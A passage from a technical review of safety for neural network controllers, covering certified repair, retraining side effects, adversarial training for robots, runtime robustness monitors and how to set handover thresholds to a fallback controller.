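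Training starts from randomly chosen states and continues until the function meets its conditions at all of them. A verifier then checks the states in between by dividing the state space into boxes and, for each box, looking for an action that satisfies the condition throughout. If it can't confirm a box, it splits the box and tries again. When it finds a state that breaks a condition, it adds that state to the training set, and training resumes from the previous weights. The loop ends when the verifier has approved every box or time runs out. The verifier may reject a valid function if the boxes become too small to split further, but it never approves an invalid one.

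For an example system with two state variables, the loop took about 8 minutes and returned

h(x) = 1 + 0.62x₁ + 0.11x₂ − 1.14x₁² − 1.02x₁x₂ − 1.19x₂²

The safety rule requires x₁² + x₂² to be at most 3. The state (1, 1) satisfies this, but h is −1.62 there, so the state lies outside the region where h guarantees that the system will stay safe. A larger region would interfere less with normal operation, so Shakhesi and colleagues added a training loss term that rewards size.

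Once the function is ready, an optimiser uses it at every step to change the ordinary controller's action as little as possible while meeting the condition. This training does not alter the ordinary controller, so it cannot remove any of that controller's skills. The guarantee holds for the mathematical model of the system and the stated limit on disturbances. The second example, a cart balancing a pole, has four state variables and took about 12 minutes. Verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The study does not compare the method with any other.

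### What else changes when a network changes

Because a neural network uses the same weights for many inputs, retraining on one failure can cause forgetting, a loss of accuracy on inputs the network used to handle well. Even the single training step above raised the network's error from zero to about 2 centimetres on an image with pixel values (0.2, 0.9) and a true offset of −0.5 metres.

One remedy is to keep training on the old cases. Shakhesi and colleagues keep every counterexample and require the new function to satisfy the conditions on all of them. The ship's pool is less strict. It holds 1,024 scenarios and gains 16 new ones each round, so a scenario drops out after 64 rounds. After that, nothing directly prevents the controller from repeating its mistake on that scenario.

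Kresse and colleagues measured how much retraining changes a controller's behaviour, using a task in which a car must not hit the slower car ahead. They trained five controllers, then fine-tuned each on failures a verifier had found, along with examples of the original controller's safe behaviour to limit unwanted changes. They compared this with their own repair method, ReachECO, which alters individual actions and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged.

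ReachECO repairs controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. A verifier calculates, step by step, all the states the car might reach. When some of them lead to a collision, ReachECO looks for a different action in the cells that contain them. If no action there avoids the collision, it goes back one step and looks for a change that keeps the car safe for one step longer. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for a set of changes that satisfies all the repairs. Finally, the verifier recalculates the run from the first affected step, because a changed action takes the car to new states.

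In the table below, the losing set is the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. Some methods received this set in advance, while the others received only the states that count as collisions.

| Method | Losing set given | Certified safe | Behaviour changed | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, same type of controller | yes | yes | 96.9% | 0.324 |
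| Fine-tuning, standard neural network | yes | yes | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym, which retrains on a safety score | no | no | 41.4% | 0.151 |

Fine-tuning produced controllers that passed verification, so retraining on counterexamples can work when a verifier guides it. It also changed nearly all the behaviour of one type of controller, even though the training data included examples of safe behaviour. It changed about half of the standard neural network's behaviour, but the changes were no larger on average than ReachECO's. The standard network started out safer, so the two rows are not exactly comparable.

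Retraining without a verifier did worse. After 200,000 further training steps with STLGym, none of the controllers was safe in all test runs, and some earned much less reward than before. By contrast, ReachECO raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. A local repair therefore doesn't have to reduce performance, at least when the original controller's failures were lowering its reward.

ReachECO requires a controller with a special structure and a model of the vehicle's motion. Kresse and colleagues tested it only on systems with few state variables, and they say that extending it to larger systems is the main open problem. It is not ready for controllers that steer by camera images.

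*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also limits the changes to one area. The systems start with a barrier certificate, a learned function that proves the controller avoids all known obstacles, but the proof doesn't cover a new obstacle that appears later. The failures come from a changed environment rather than adversarial inputs, but engineers must still choose between retraining everything and repairing one part.

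The method draws a box around the new obstacle and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it first tries to fix the certificate by changing only the last layer of its network. If this fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and as a last resort it retrains both within the box. It also checks the border, because a vehicle must stay protected as it crosses from one certificate's area into the other's.

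Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated systems. Local repair succeeded every time. Full retraining succeeded only for the first obstacle on three of the systems and otherwise exceeded its two-hour limit. The paper reports that local repair was 17.3 times faster on average where full retraining succeeded, but that average covers only three cases, with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. Full retraining's frequent failure to finish in time is the more important result. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the original ones.

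Lv and colleagues also compared repair with shielding, in which a monitor checks every action and overrides the unsafe ones. On one system with three new obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times over 200 runs and used 573 seconds of computing, and 97% of the runs succeeded. The three repairs took 96 seconds in total, and all 200 runs succeeded. They consider shielding more suitable for obstacles that soon disappear, where a permanent repair would be wasted.

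### The case against adversarial training for robots

Lechner and colleagues argue that average accuracy doesn't show how adversarial training affects a robot, because a network can lose a few percentage points of accuracy in different ways, with different effects on how the robot moves. They count a loss above a limit η as an error and define three types of error.

A transient error affects a single input, while the loss on all inputs close to it stays below η. For example, the taxiing network might misjudge one image and get the next one right. A systematic error affects every input, for example if the network always estimates the aircraft's position half a metre too far to the left. A conditional error affects one part of the input space, where the average loss is above η while the average elsewhere is below it. This would happen if the network failed only when a side marking was in view.

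The theorem covers a generalised form of adversarial training. Engineers choose any regions of the input space, called safety domains, instead of small neighbourhoods around the training examples, and specify the correct output in each region. Training then minimises the ordinary average loss plus a weight λ times the average worst-case loss in the domains, until the worst loss in any domain is at most δ. According to the theorem, the trained network's expected loss is at least as high outside the domains as inside them.

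In the proof, Lechner and colleagues assume that the task is too hard for the network to get its average training loss below δ, and that its loss on new data is no lower than on the training data. The overall average loss is therefore at least δ. No loss inside the domains is above δ, so the average outside must be at least δ. For example, if δ is 0.1, the overall loss is 0.3 and the domains contain 20% of the data, then the domains contribute at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the overall loss. The average loss outside is then at least (0.3 − 0.02) / 0.8 = 0.35.

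This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It compares one network's behavior in two parts of the input space, but does not compare that network with an ordinarily trained one. A network could satisfy the theorem and still be better than the ordinary one throughout the input space.

The comparison with ordinary training comes from a second argument, which concludes that the inputs that get worse lie outside the domains but near their borders. This argument also assumes that distant inputs do not affect each other's errors and that retraining a network does not introduce errors. The second assumption is questionable, given how much fine-tuning changed Kresse and colleagues' controllers. The printed proof also reverses an inequality, which places the affected inputs far from the domains instead of near them. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it better than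 the proof does.

The experiment used a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network uses camera images to recognise the gestures that switch following on and off. A second network turns 541 distance readings from a laser scanner into one of seven driving commands. Lechner and colleagues tested each network in seven standard scenarios.

Lechner and colleagues trained the camera network with pixel changes of up to 0, 1 or 2 steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The networks trained with limits of 0 and 1 each misread 2 gestures, and the one with a limit of 2 misread 18. Its errors occurred in all seven scenarios, and the researchers interpret them as transient. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.4% with a limit of 0 to 92.8% with a limit of 1 and 71.9% with a limit of 2. The network with a limit of 2 did not become robust either, as it recognised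 only 32.5% of the attacked training images, about what guessing between three answers would achieve.

The rule enforced on the driving network forbids driving forward when an object is close. Level 1 of the rule applies when at least three neighbouring readings are below 20 centimetres, and level 2 applies when at least one reading is. Level 3 also covers cases where the other objects in view are further away.

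| Training | Accuracy on new data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 network could not get around boxes or through a narrow hallway, and the level 2 network also failed to pass through a gate. These failures happened only while the robot was driving forward, in situations close to the ones the rule covers, which fits the prediction of conditional errors near the borders. The ordinary network completed every scenario, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres in front of it. The other three networks were provably immune to this.

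Which robot is safer depends on how often such an input occurs. The seven scenarios tested whether the robot could do its job, and none included an attack. The results show a loss of usefulness more clearly than a loss of safety, because a robot that stops in a hallway has failed the scenario but may not have endangered anyone.

These results also come from one robot and small data sets, with 1,825 images for the camera network and 2,705 scans for the driving network. Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers of the camera network, which limited how much adversarial training could change the way it processes images. A larger network with more data might lose less performance. The experiment is a good reason to test a retrained controller on its whole task, but it doesn't settle whether adversarial training can work for robots in general.

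### How to test a retrained controller

Replaying the old failures is the easiest test, but the least informative. A retrained controller steers the aircraft slightly differently, so the recorded pixel changes occur when the aircraft is in different positions from before. Julian and colleagues traced one failure to a gap between the painted dashes. A retrained controller might pass a replay of that failure only because the aircraft crosses the centreline a few metres further on, even though the controller still has the same weakness.

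A fair test of retraining requires several new searches against the retrained network. The search used by Kötz and colleagues missed an existing failure four times out of ten, so a single search like it would have about a 40% chance of finding nothing even if retraining had changed nothing. Five independent searches would all miss the failure only about 1% of the time. The searches before and after retraining also need the same budget, because a smaller search afterward could find fewer failures even if the network hadn't improved.

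The new searches should include a method that played no part in the training, because a network can learn to resist one kind of attack while remaining vulnerable to others. Müller and colleagues' results partly test this. Their difficult scenarios came from all three optimisers, so each ship also faced scenarios that other optimisers had found. The three groups of ships did about equally well. But all three optimisers used the same score, and they could only change the other vessel's manoeuvres, so the test would not reveal a weakness to fog, faulty sensors or a third ship.

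A verifier can find problems that sampling misses. One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers, for a simulated car that drives around two obstacles, had no failures in 1,000 random runs. If the runs are independent, this rules out a failure rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The verifier still found a possible collision after three steps, and ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells before the controller passed. The collision may be rare, or it may never occur, because the verifier overestimates the set of states the car can reach.

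The same test should also measure ordinary performance, on scenarios that match real use. The ship study would have looked like a clear success if it had reported only compliance within encounters. It looks less clearly successful once the number of arrivals and the number of violations per trip are included.

Engineers can also measure how large a disturbance has to be before a search finds a failure. For the original taxiing controller, a pixel limit of 0.028 was enough. Suppose that after retraining, repeated searches of the same size find no failures at any limit up to 0.035, and the aircraft stays as close to the centreline on unaltered images as before. That would be good evidence that the controller handles this kind of disturbance better. Showing that it no longer fails on a replay of the old 26-step sequence would add very little.

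## How can resilience be measured while the system runs?

Retraining does not fix all of a network's failures, so a monitor has to check on each input whether the network should stay in control. The check has to be fast, because a controller that issues 20 commands a second has only 50 milliseconds for each, and running the network uses part of that.

Direct measures test how much the current input can change before the output changes. Indirect measures use other signs of trouble, such as disagreement between several networks, and usually need less computation.

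### Attacking each input as it arrives

A monitor doesn't need the exact adversarial distance of an input, only whether it is above or below the deferral threshold. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, test this by running a gradient attack on every input:

1. Run the network on the image and record the output.
2. Search for an image with a different output, changing each pixel by no more than the threshold.
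3. If the search succeeds, abstain. In a vehicle, this would mean handing over to the fallback controller.
4. If the search fails, use the recorded output.

Laidlaw and Feizi built the test for classifiers. For a steering network, it would also need a tolerance, such as 2 degrees of steering angle.

A weak search can miss a change that exists and leave the network in control on a fragile input. More gradient steps make the search stronger, but they have to run one after another. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of test, with 10 steps per colour photograph and 20 per handwritten digit. If running the network once takes 1 millisecond and a gradient step takes three times as long, 10 steps take 30 milliseconds. That fits into a loop running 20 times a second, but not into one running 50 times a second.

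### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certified radius. The monitor adds random noise to every pixel, runs the network on the noisy image and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The most common output becomes the answer. If that output has a probability p of more than one half under the noise, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal, which converts a probability into the number of standard deviations below which that share of a bell curve lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, the inverse normal is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

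The formula comes from the case of a linear classifier. If the boundary is 0.64 away and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise has to move the image at least 1.28 standard deviations towards the boundary to cross it. This happens for 10% of the noisy copies, so the other 90% get the same output. For the same level of agreement, a curved boundary can't make the radius smaller.

When there are more than two possible outputs, using the runner-up's probability as well can give a larger radius. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, gives this radius as σ/2 times the difference between the inverse normal values of the top two probabilities. With probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10 and the same noise, the radius is 0.45, compared with 0.26 from the simpler formula.

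The radius measures the straight-line length of the whole change to an image. If the change is spread evenly, a radius of 0.64 allows each of the 128 pixels in a shrunken runway image to change by about 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full colour image has 216,000 numbers, so each can change by only about 0.0014, or a third of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

The main drawback comes from having to estimate p. To avoid overstating the radius, the monitor has to use a lower confidence bound on p instead of the observed share. If 90 of 100 noisy copies agree, the 95% lower bound is about 0.84, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.49. Even if all 100 agree, the radius is only 0.94, so a monitor with a threshold of 1 would hand over every time. Certifying a larger radius takes more samples. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *RRISE* that standard smoothing uses up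 to 100,000 samples per image, which took about 110 seconds for a large photograph on an older graphics card.

The certificate also applies only to the majority answer, so it gives no guarantee if the vehicle acts on the network's output for the original image. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that the network usually has to train on noisy images. Without this training, its answers vary too much under noise to give useful radii, but the training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

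Park and colleagues do the sampling before deployment. They run the noisy copies of the training images once, then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the resulting probabilities from the original image. Because the surrogate can be too confident, they measure its overestimates on held-out images and subtract a fixed margin from every later prediction. If the surrogate predicts 0.93 and the margin is 0.03, the radius is again 0.64. Each new image needs one run of the surrogate, and the method's certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing with a fixed number of samples. The savings per image make up for the preparation after about 100,000 images, which a controller running 20 times a second would process in 83 minutes.

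This certificate is weaker in that it holds only with a stated probability, and only for new images of the same kind as the held-out ones. An attacker, who chooses the images, could look for one on which the surrogate overestimates by more than the margin.

Lin and colleagues run the network once and estimate how noise in the image would spread to the output. They then draw samples from a simple distribution over the output probabilities, which is much faster than running the network again. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on two small computers, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Raspberry Pi 4. The largest speed-up would cut 100 seconds to 0.2 seconds, which is still too slow for 20 commands a second. The calculation also treats the network as nearly linear around the image, so the certificate is only as reliable as that approximation.

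### Estimating the effect of random disturbances

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, measure how likely a random disturbance is to cause a confident mistake. Scratches on a lens or interference in a data link are examples of the disturbances they have in mind. Since such mistakes can be too rare to count directly, they estimate the probability from how close the network comes to making one:

1. Create 1,000 randomly disturbed copies of the image.
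2. For each copy, record the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these values follow a bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
4. Use the curve to estimate how often the value would exceed a limit, such as 60%.

In one example, the values averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The limit of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so roughly 96% of random disturbances would not cause a confident mistake.

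The procedure took 37 minutes for 10,000 images, or about 0.22 seconds per image. It gave no result for almost 10% of them, because the values didn't follow a bell curve even after the transformation. A monitor that treated every missing result as an alarm would hand over to the fallback controller on almost one image in ten for that reason alone. Levy and Katz designed the method for assessing a network before use, when speed and missing results matter less.

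Their claim that the scores are sound because a statistical test confirms the bell curve is too strong, since 1,000 samples contain little information about events much rarer than one in 1,000. Random disturbances can also miss the directions an attacker would choose. In Julian and colleagues' taxiing tests, random pixel changes were much less harmful than calculated ones of the same size.

### Disagreement between networks

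An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The monitor runs all of them on each image and measures how much their outputs differ. If five taxiing networks estimate offsets between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, the monitor raises no alarm. If their estimates range from −6 to 2 metres, at least some of them must be badly wrong. Using five networks instead of one adds four runs per image, which suitable hardware can do in parallel.

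A version that takes less computation uses a single network. Laidlaw and Feizi describe an earlier detector that classifies an image before and after applying a noise filter and raises an alarm if the two labels differ. This adds one run of the filter and a second run of the network.

Agreement among networks is weak evidence when they have all learned the same mistake. Five networks trained on the same runway images might all follow a painted side marking and return nearly the same wrong offset. Park and colleagues point out that ensembles and similar signals need little computation but don't certify anything about nearby inputs.

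### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution monitors reject inputs that differ from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from monitors that check the operating conditions and from monitors that look for unusual behaviour in the network's internal values and outputs. The paper tests monitors on runway detection during landing.

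*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple out-of-distribution rule. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features. The classifier finds the training image with the closest features. It returns that image's label if the distance is within a limit τ and abstains otherwise. Comparing an image's 512 features with those of 50,000 stored images takes about 26 million multiplications, fewer than a large image network needs for a single run.

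They prove that abstaining helps against an attacker who can move the features any distance in a random direction. Without abstention, every point in the feature space must have a label, so at least one class fills no more than half of a very large region around the data. For nearly all inputs from that class, a random direction leads to a wrong label almost half the time. With abstention, the attacker must come within τ of a training image from another class, and a random line rarely passes that close in a space with many dimensions. The attacker's chance of success is at most the number of training images times a fraction raised to roughly the number of dimensions. With 10,000 images and a fraction of 0.5, this bound is about 1% for 20 dimensions and 0.001% for 30.

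A smaller τ lowers that fraction but causes more abstentions. The result also depends on the attacker being unable to choose the direction, which a gradient attack can do. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could move the features any distance in any direction would always win.

This kind of monitor might also have missed the morning side marking, which appeared in an ordinary runway scene.

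### Using records of past errors

A monitor can also learn directly from known failures, as Chakraborty and colleagues' classifier does for the taxiing task. Checking each image takes only one run of a second network, but the classifier may miss failures unlike those in its training data. A later section compares it with other detectors on that task.

*XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (Sanad, Sikal and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that forecasts how fast a processor will run its current program. The system stores an expected error for each type of input and looks it up before the network makes a prediction.

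1. Before deployment, convert the training inputs into features and group similar ones into clusters.
2. For each cluster, store the error that 90% of its training inputs stay below.
3. During operation, convert the new input into features and find its most probable cluster.
4. If the stored error is above a chosen limit, use a conservative fallback. Otherwise, run the network and attach the stored error to the forecast as a margin.

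In tests on programs left out of training, all on one type of processor core, 96% of the forecasts stayed within their margins, which averaged 2.87%. Using the largest training error as the margin for every input covered 99% of forecasts, but that margin was 20.28%. The reduction of about 17% given in the abstract matches the difference in percentage points; the relative reduction is about 86%.

Some results were poor despite these averages. When the tests covered two types of core, fewer than half of the forecasts for one program stayed within their margins. The method also assigns every input to its most probable cluster, even if the input is far from all of them, so a completely new input can receive a low stored error. In these tests, the features came from the first two layers of the forecasting network, so switching to the fallback skipped only the remaining layers. Sanad and colleagues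 call the extra computing time negligible but don't give a figure.

### When a stable output is wrong

An attacked input may already be on the wrong side of the boundary when the monitor tests it. Suppose an image is 2 brightness steps from the boundary and an attacker can change every pixel by up to 8 steps. The attacked image can then lie up to 6 steps inside the wrong class. At that distance, a monitor with a threshold of 4 steps accepts the wrong answer as stable. Randomised smoothing has the same problem, because it can correctly certify that a wrong answer is stable.

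Laidlaw and Feizi use this reasoning to limit how often such attacks can succeed. They make the adversarial distance negative when the network's answer is wrong. Changing an image by some amount can lower this signed distance by at most the same amount. If the threshold is 4, an attacker has to lower the signed distance to −4 to get a wrong answer accepted. With a budget of 8 steps, this is possible only if the original image had a signed distance of 4 or less.

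They tested such thresholds on an adversarially trained network using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

| Threshold (brightness steps) | Correct on ordinary images | Abstains | Wrong | Attack gets a wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

With a threshold of 4 steps, the network failed to give a correct answer on 37.1% of ordinary images. According to the theorem, attacks can succeed at no more than this rate, and the measured rate was 29.2%. The share of wrong answers among those the monitor accepted fell from 22.9% without a threshold to about 10% at 4 steps and 5% at 8. Distance from the boundary therefore helps identify wrong answers, but at 8 steps the monitor rejects almost half of the ordinary images.

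Chen and colleagues chose a much smaller threshold to avoid this. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.0055 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.4 brightness steps, and it rejected about 5% of the ordinary images that the network classified correctly. They then designed attacks to find images on which the answer is wrong and stays wrong when the monitor tests it. They counted a test image as a failure if the system rejected or misclassified the unaltered version, or accepted a wrong answer under attack. With attacks of up to 8 brightness steps, their best version failed on 42.9% of the images, compared with 50.0% for the best alternative, which rejected low-confidence answers. With attacks of up to 16 steps, the figures were 78.1% and 84.9%. The stability test reduced failures, but not enough to protect a vehicle against these attacks.

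### Training the network to abstain

Instead of adding a stability test to a finished network, engineers can train the network and its abstention region together. Laidlaw and Feizi's method, CARL, adds "abstain" to the list of possible outputs. For each attacked training image, the loss is

−log(p_correct + p_abstain)

where the two terms are the probabilities the network gives to the correct label and to abstaining. If these are 0.05 and 0.90, the loss is about 0.05. Ordinary adversarial training counts only the correct label and would give a loss of 3.0. The network can therefore learn to abstain on attacked images it can't classify, including some that a distance test would accept as stable. A second loss term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, because otherwise the network could abstain on everything. A weight between the two terms sets how cautious the network becomes.

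One version of CARL classified 64.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, abstained on 34.3% and got 1.3% wrong. Under attack, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 28.2% of the images. The distance test, at a threshold of 4, got far more ordinary images wrong (7.0%) but did only slightly worse under attack. CARL's attack test was harder, however, because it used six kinds of attack instead of one. CARL also needs no search during operation, so it adds almost no computing time.

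Training can't cover every attack. Laidlaw and Feizi found that a network trained against one of their attacks tended to be weak against another, so they alternated between attacks during training. The network also didn't always learn to abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Most versions abstained on nearly all images of pure noise, but the version that abstained least often on ordinary images never abstained on noise.

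Chen and colleagues criticise earlier work of this kind for never penalising the rejection of a disturbed image. They tested CCAT, which trains a network to have low confidence on attacked images and then rejects low-confidence answers. When no rejection of a disturbed image counted as a failure, CCAT failed on 16.8% of handwritten digits. When rejecting an image changed by at most 0.015 also counted as a failure, its failure rate rose to 92.6%, while that of their own method stayed at 3.9%. In a vehicle, a monitor as sensitive as CCAT could hand over to the fallback controller because of slight sensor noise.

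Later theory suggests that choosing a good training loss is difficult. In *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024) study linear classifiers that can abstain for a fixed penalty. They prove that minimising a convex loss, the easiest kind to optimise, does not reliably lead to the best decisions under attack. They propose two non-convex losses, but test them only on artificial data. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes networks with separate outputs for prediction and rejection, and presents them as a reason to combine several signals instead of relying on one confidence estimate.

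### Which signals are fast enough?

None of these studies timed its method in a vehicle's control loop. The estimates below assume that each run of the network takes 1 millisecond, runs are sequential, and a gradient step takes as long as three runs.

| Signal | Extra work per input | Estimated time | Fits 20 commands a second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with 10 steps | 10 gradient steps | 30 ms | yes |
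| Attack with 100 steps | 100 gradient steps | 300 ms | no |
| Randomised smoothing | 10,000 runs | 10 s | no |
| Smoothing with a surrogate | 1 run | 1 ms | yes |
| Random disturbances (RoMA) | 1,000 runs | 1 s | no |
| Ensemble of five | 4 runs | 4 ms | yes |
| Distance from training data | comparison with stored features | about 1 ms | yes |
| Classifier trained on failures | 1 run of a second network | 1 ms | yes |
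| Stored error per cluster | comparison with the clusters | under 1 ms | yes |
| Trained abstention (CARL) | none | 0 ms | yes |

Levy and Katz measured 0.22 seconds per image for RoMA, which is less than the estimate in the table but still too long for 20 commands a second. Processing many disturbed copies at once could speed up RoMA and randomised smoothing, but it wouldn't help gradient attacks much, because each step depends on the one before. A small network like the one for taxiing may run in much less than a millisecond, which would leave time for longer attacks.

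A slow test can still run on some of the images, while the fast signals cover the rest. If the test takes 0.22 seconds, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves about 1.1 metres between results. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) also suggests combining uncertainty estimates, out-of-distribution detection and defences against adversarial inputs. But a system that hands over whenever any one signal raises an alarm will have more false alarms. If two independent signals each flag 5% of safe inputs, together they flag almost 10%, so the thresholds have to account for the combination.

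## Where should the handover threshold be set?

After choosing a signal, engineers have to set the handover threshold, which can matter as much as the signal. They can derive it from the consequences of failures and handovers, the largest attack they expect, the share of failures the monitor has to catch, or the errors the rest of the control system can tolerate.

### Costs of failures and handovers

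Let p_network be the probability of a failure if the network stays in control for the rest of the run, and p_fallback the probability if the fallback takes over now. A failure costs C_failure. A handover costs C_handover even if nothing goes wrong, for example because the aircraft stops and blocks the taxiway. Leaving the network in control costs p_network × C_failure on average, while handing over costs C_handover + p_fallback × C_failure. Handing over is cheaper when

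p_network − p_fallback > C_handover / C_failure

Suppose leaving the runway costs 1,000,000 and an unplanned stop costs 5,000, or 0.5% as much. If the fallback fails 0.2% of the time, it should take over once the network's failure probability exceeds 0.7%, the sum of the two percentages. If the fallback is an inattentive human who fails 2% of the time, the threshold rises to 2.5%. A rule based only on the network's failure probability would hand over too early in the second case and make accidents more likely.

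To use this rule with a score such as adversarial distance, engineers have to convert the score into a failure probability. They can group held-out runs by score and count the failures in each group, as in this invented example.

| Adversarial distance | Runs that fail under the network | With the 0.2% fallback | With the 2% fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 4% | hand over | hand over |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1% | hand over | keep the network |
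| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3% | keep the network | keep the network |
| above 0.6 | 0.05% | keep the network | keep the network |

The threshold is 0.4 with the better fallback and 0.2 with the worse one.

The idea comes from work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces this work back to papers by Chow and Hellman in 1970. Chow's rule assigns a cost of 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed cost c to a rejection. In the two-class version given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and rejects anything in between. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers only when one label has a probability above 80%. Chow's rule is the cost rule above with a fallback that never fails.

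Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the limit a probability is on, not its exact value. With c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether the probability of "yes" is 88% or 96%. For a vehicle, however, the limit may be well below 1%, where small differences are hard to measure. In 1,000 runs, a failure probability of 0.5% produces 5 failures on average and one of 1% produces 10, and chance variation alone can make the two hard to distinguish.

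The network's own confidence can be an unreliable substitute for counting failures. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are difficult to estimate with deep networks. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues had already shown that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. In du Mas des Bourboux (2022), *TrustGAN*, for example, a digit classifier labelled a picture of a pangolin as a 5 with 81% confidence. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule would accept that answer. After training on generated images that provoked unjustified confidence, the figure fell to 0.4%. TrustGAN leaves the choice of threshold to the user.

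The cost rule works best for ambiguous inputs that resemble the held-out data, because engineers can count how often the network fails on them. They have no such count for inputs unlike any in the data. The rule also requires someone to assign a cost to an accident.

### The size of an attack

When an attacker chooses the inputs, past failure rates say little about the next one. Engineers can instead assume a limit on the attack. Suppose an attacker can change an image by less than ε. The monitor receives an image x′, which may be an altered version of some original image x, and calculates the certified radius R at x′. No change smaller than R can alter the network's output there. Undoing the attack is a change smaller than ε, so if R is at least ε, it can't alter the output either:

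f(x) = f(x′)

With a threshold of ε, an attack never changes the network's output on an image that the monitor doesn't hand over to the fallback controller. That output may still be wrong, because the network may also make a mistake on the original image.

An attacker may also want to cause a handover by moving an image to a point where its adversarial distance is below the threshold ε. To prevent this, the original image needs an adversarial distance of at least 2ε. A change smaller than ε can reduce the distance only by less than ε, so an image that starts at 2ε keeps more than ε. If the original distance is slightly smaller, say 2ε − s, the attacker can move the image ε − s/2 towards the nearest boundary. The remaining distance is then also ε − s/2, which is below the threshold.

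For a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and perturbations of size up to ε = 0.4, the handover threshold is a distance of 0.4 from the decision boundary. An input must be at least 0.8 from the boundary to be safe from a forced handover, because a perturbation can move it 0.4 closer.

| Original input | Distance | Without an attack | With the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | the network acts | more than 0.6 left, the network acts |
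| (1.5, 1) | 0.7 | the network acts | moved to (1.29, 0.72), 0.35 left, the fallback acts |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | the fallback acts | the fallback acts |

These distances are exact, but a certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance. A verifier could therefore return more than 2ε for the original and less than ε for the altered image if its bound is looser there. Randomised smoothing doesn't have this problem when the probabilities are exact, because its radius then changes by no more than the image does. Estimating the probabilities from samples brings back some of the problem.

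The requirement of 2ε excludes many ordinary images. In Laidlaw and Feizi's CIFAR-10 test, 30.1% of images had a distance below 4 brightness steps, and 47.7% had a distance below 8. For attacks of up to 4 steps, the monitor would hand over 30.1% of the images even without an attack, and an attacker could force a handover on about another 17.6%. The search that measured these distances can overestimate them, so the true shares may be higher.

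A threshold of ε makes sense for disturbances with a known limit, such as interference of bounded strength on a data link. It doesn't help against a new marking on the runway, because the marking can change some pixels from black to white.

### A required recall

A safety requirement may be a recall target, for example that the monitor must flag 99.5% of failures. Conformal calibration finds a threshold for this target by ranking the monitor's scores for past failures. It uses no safe examples, because recall depends only on failures.

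Suppose engineers have nine failures, and the monitor gave them these resilience scores, from lowest to highest:

0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.35, 0.52

Suppose a tenth failure of the same kind occurs. Before its score is known, it is equally likely to take any rank from first to tenth. If the monitor raises an alarm at any score up to 0.35, the eighth on the list, it misses the new failure only when that failure ranks ninth or tenth. This has a 2 in 10 chance of happening, so the recall is 80%. A recall of 90% requires a threshold of 0.52.

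Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, give the general rule. For n examples and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

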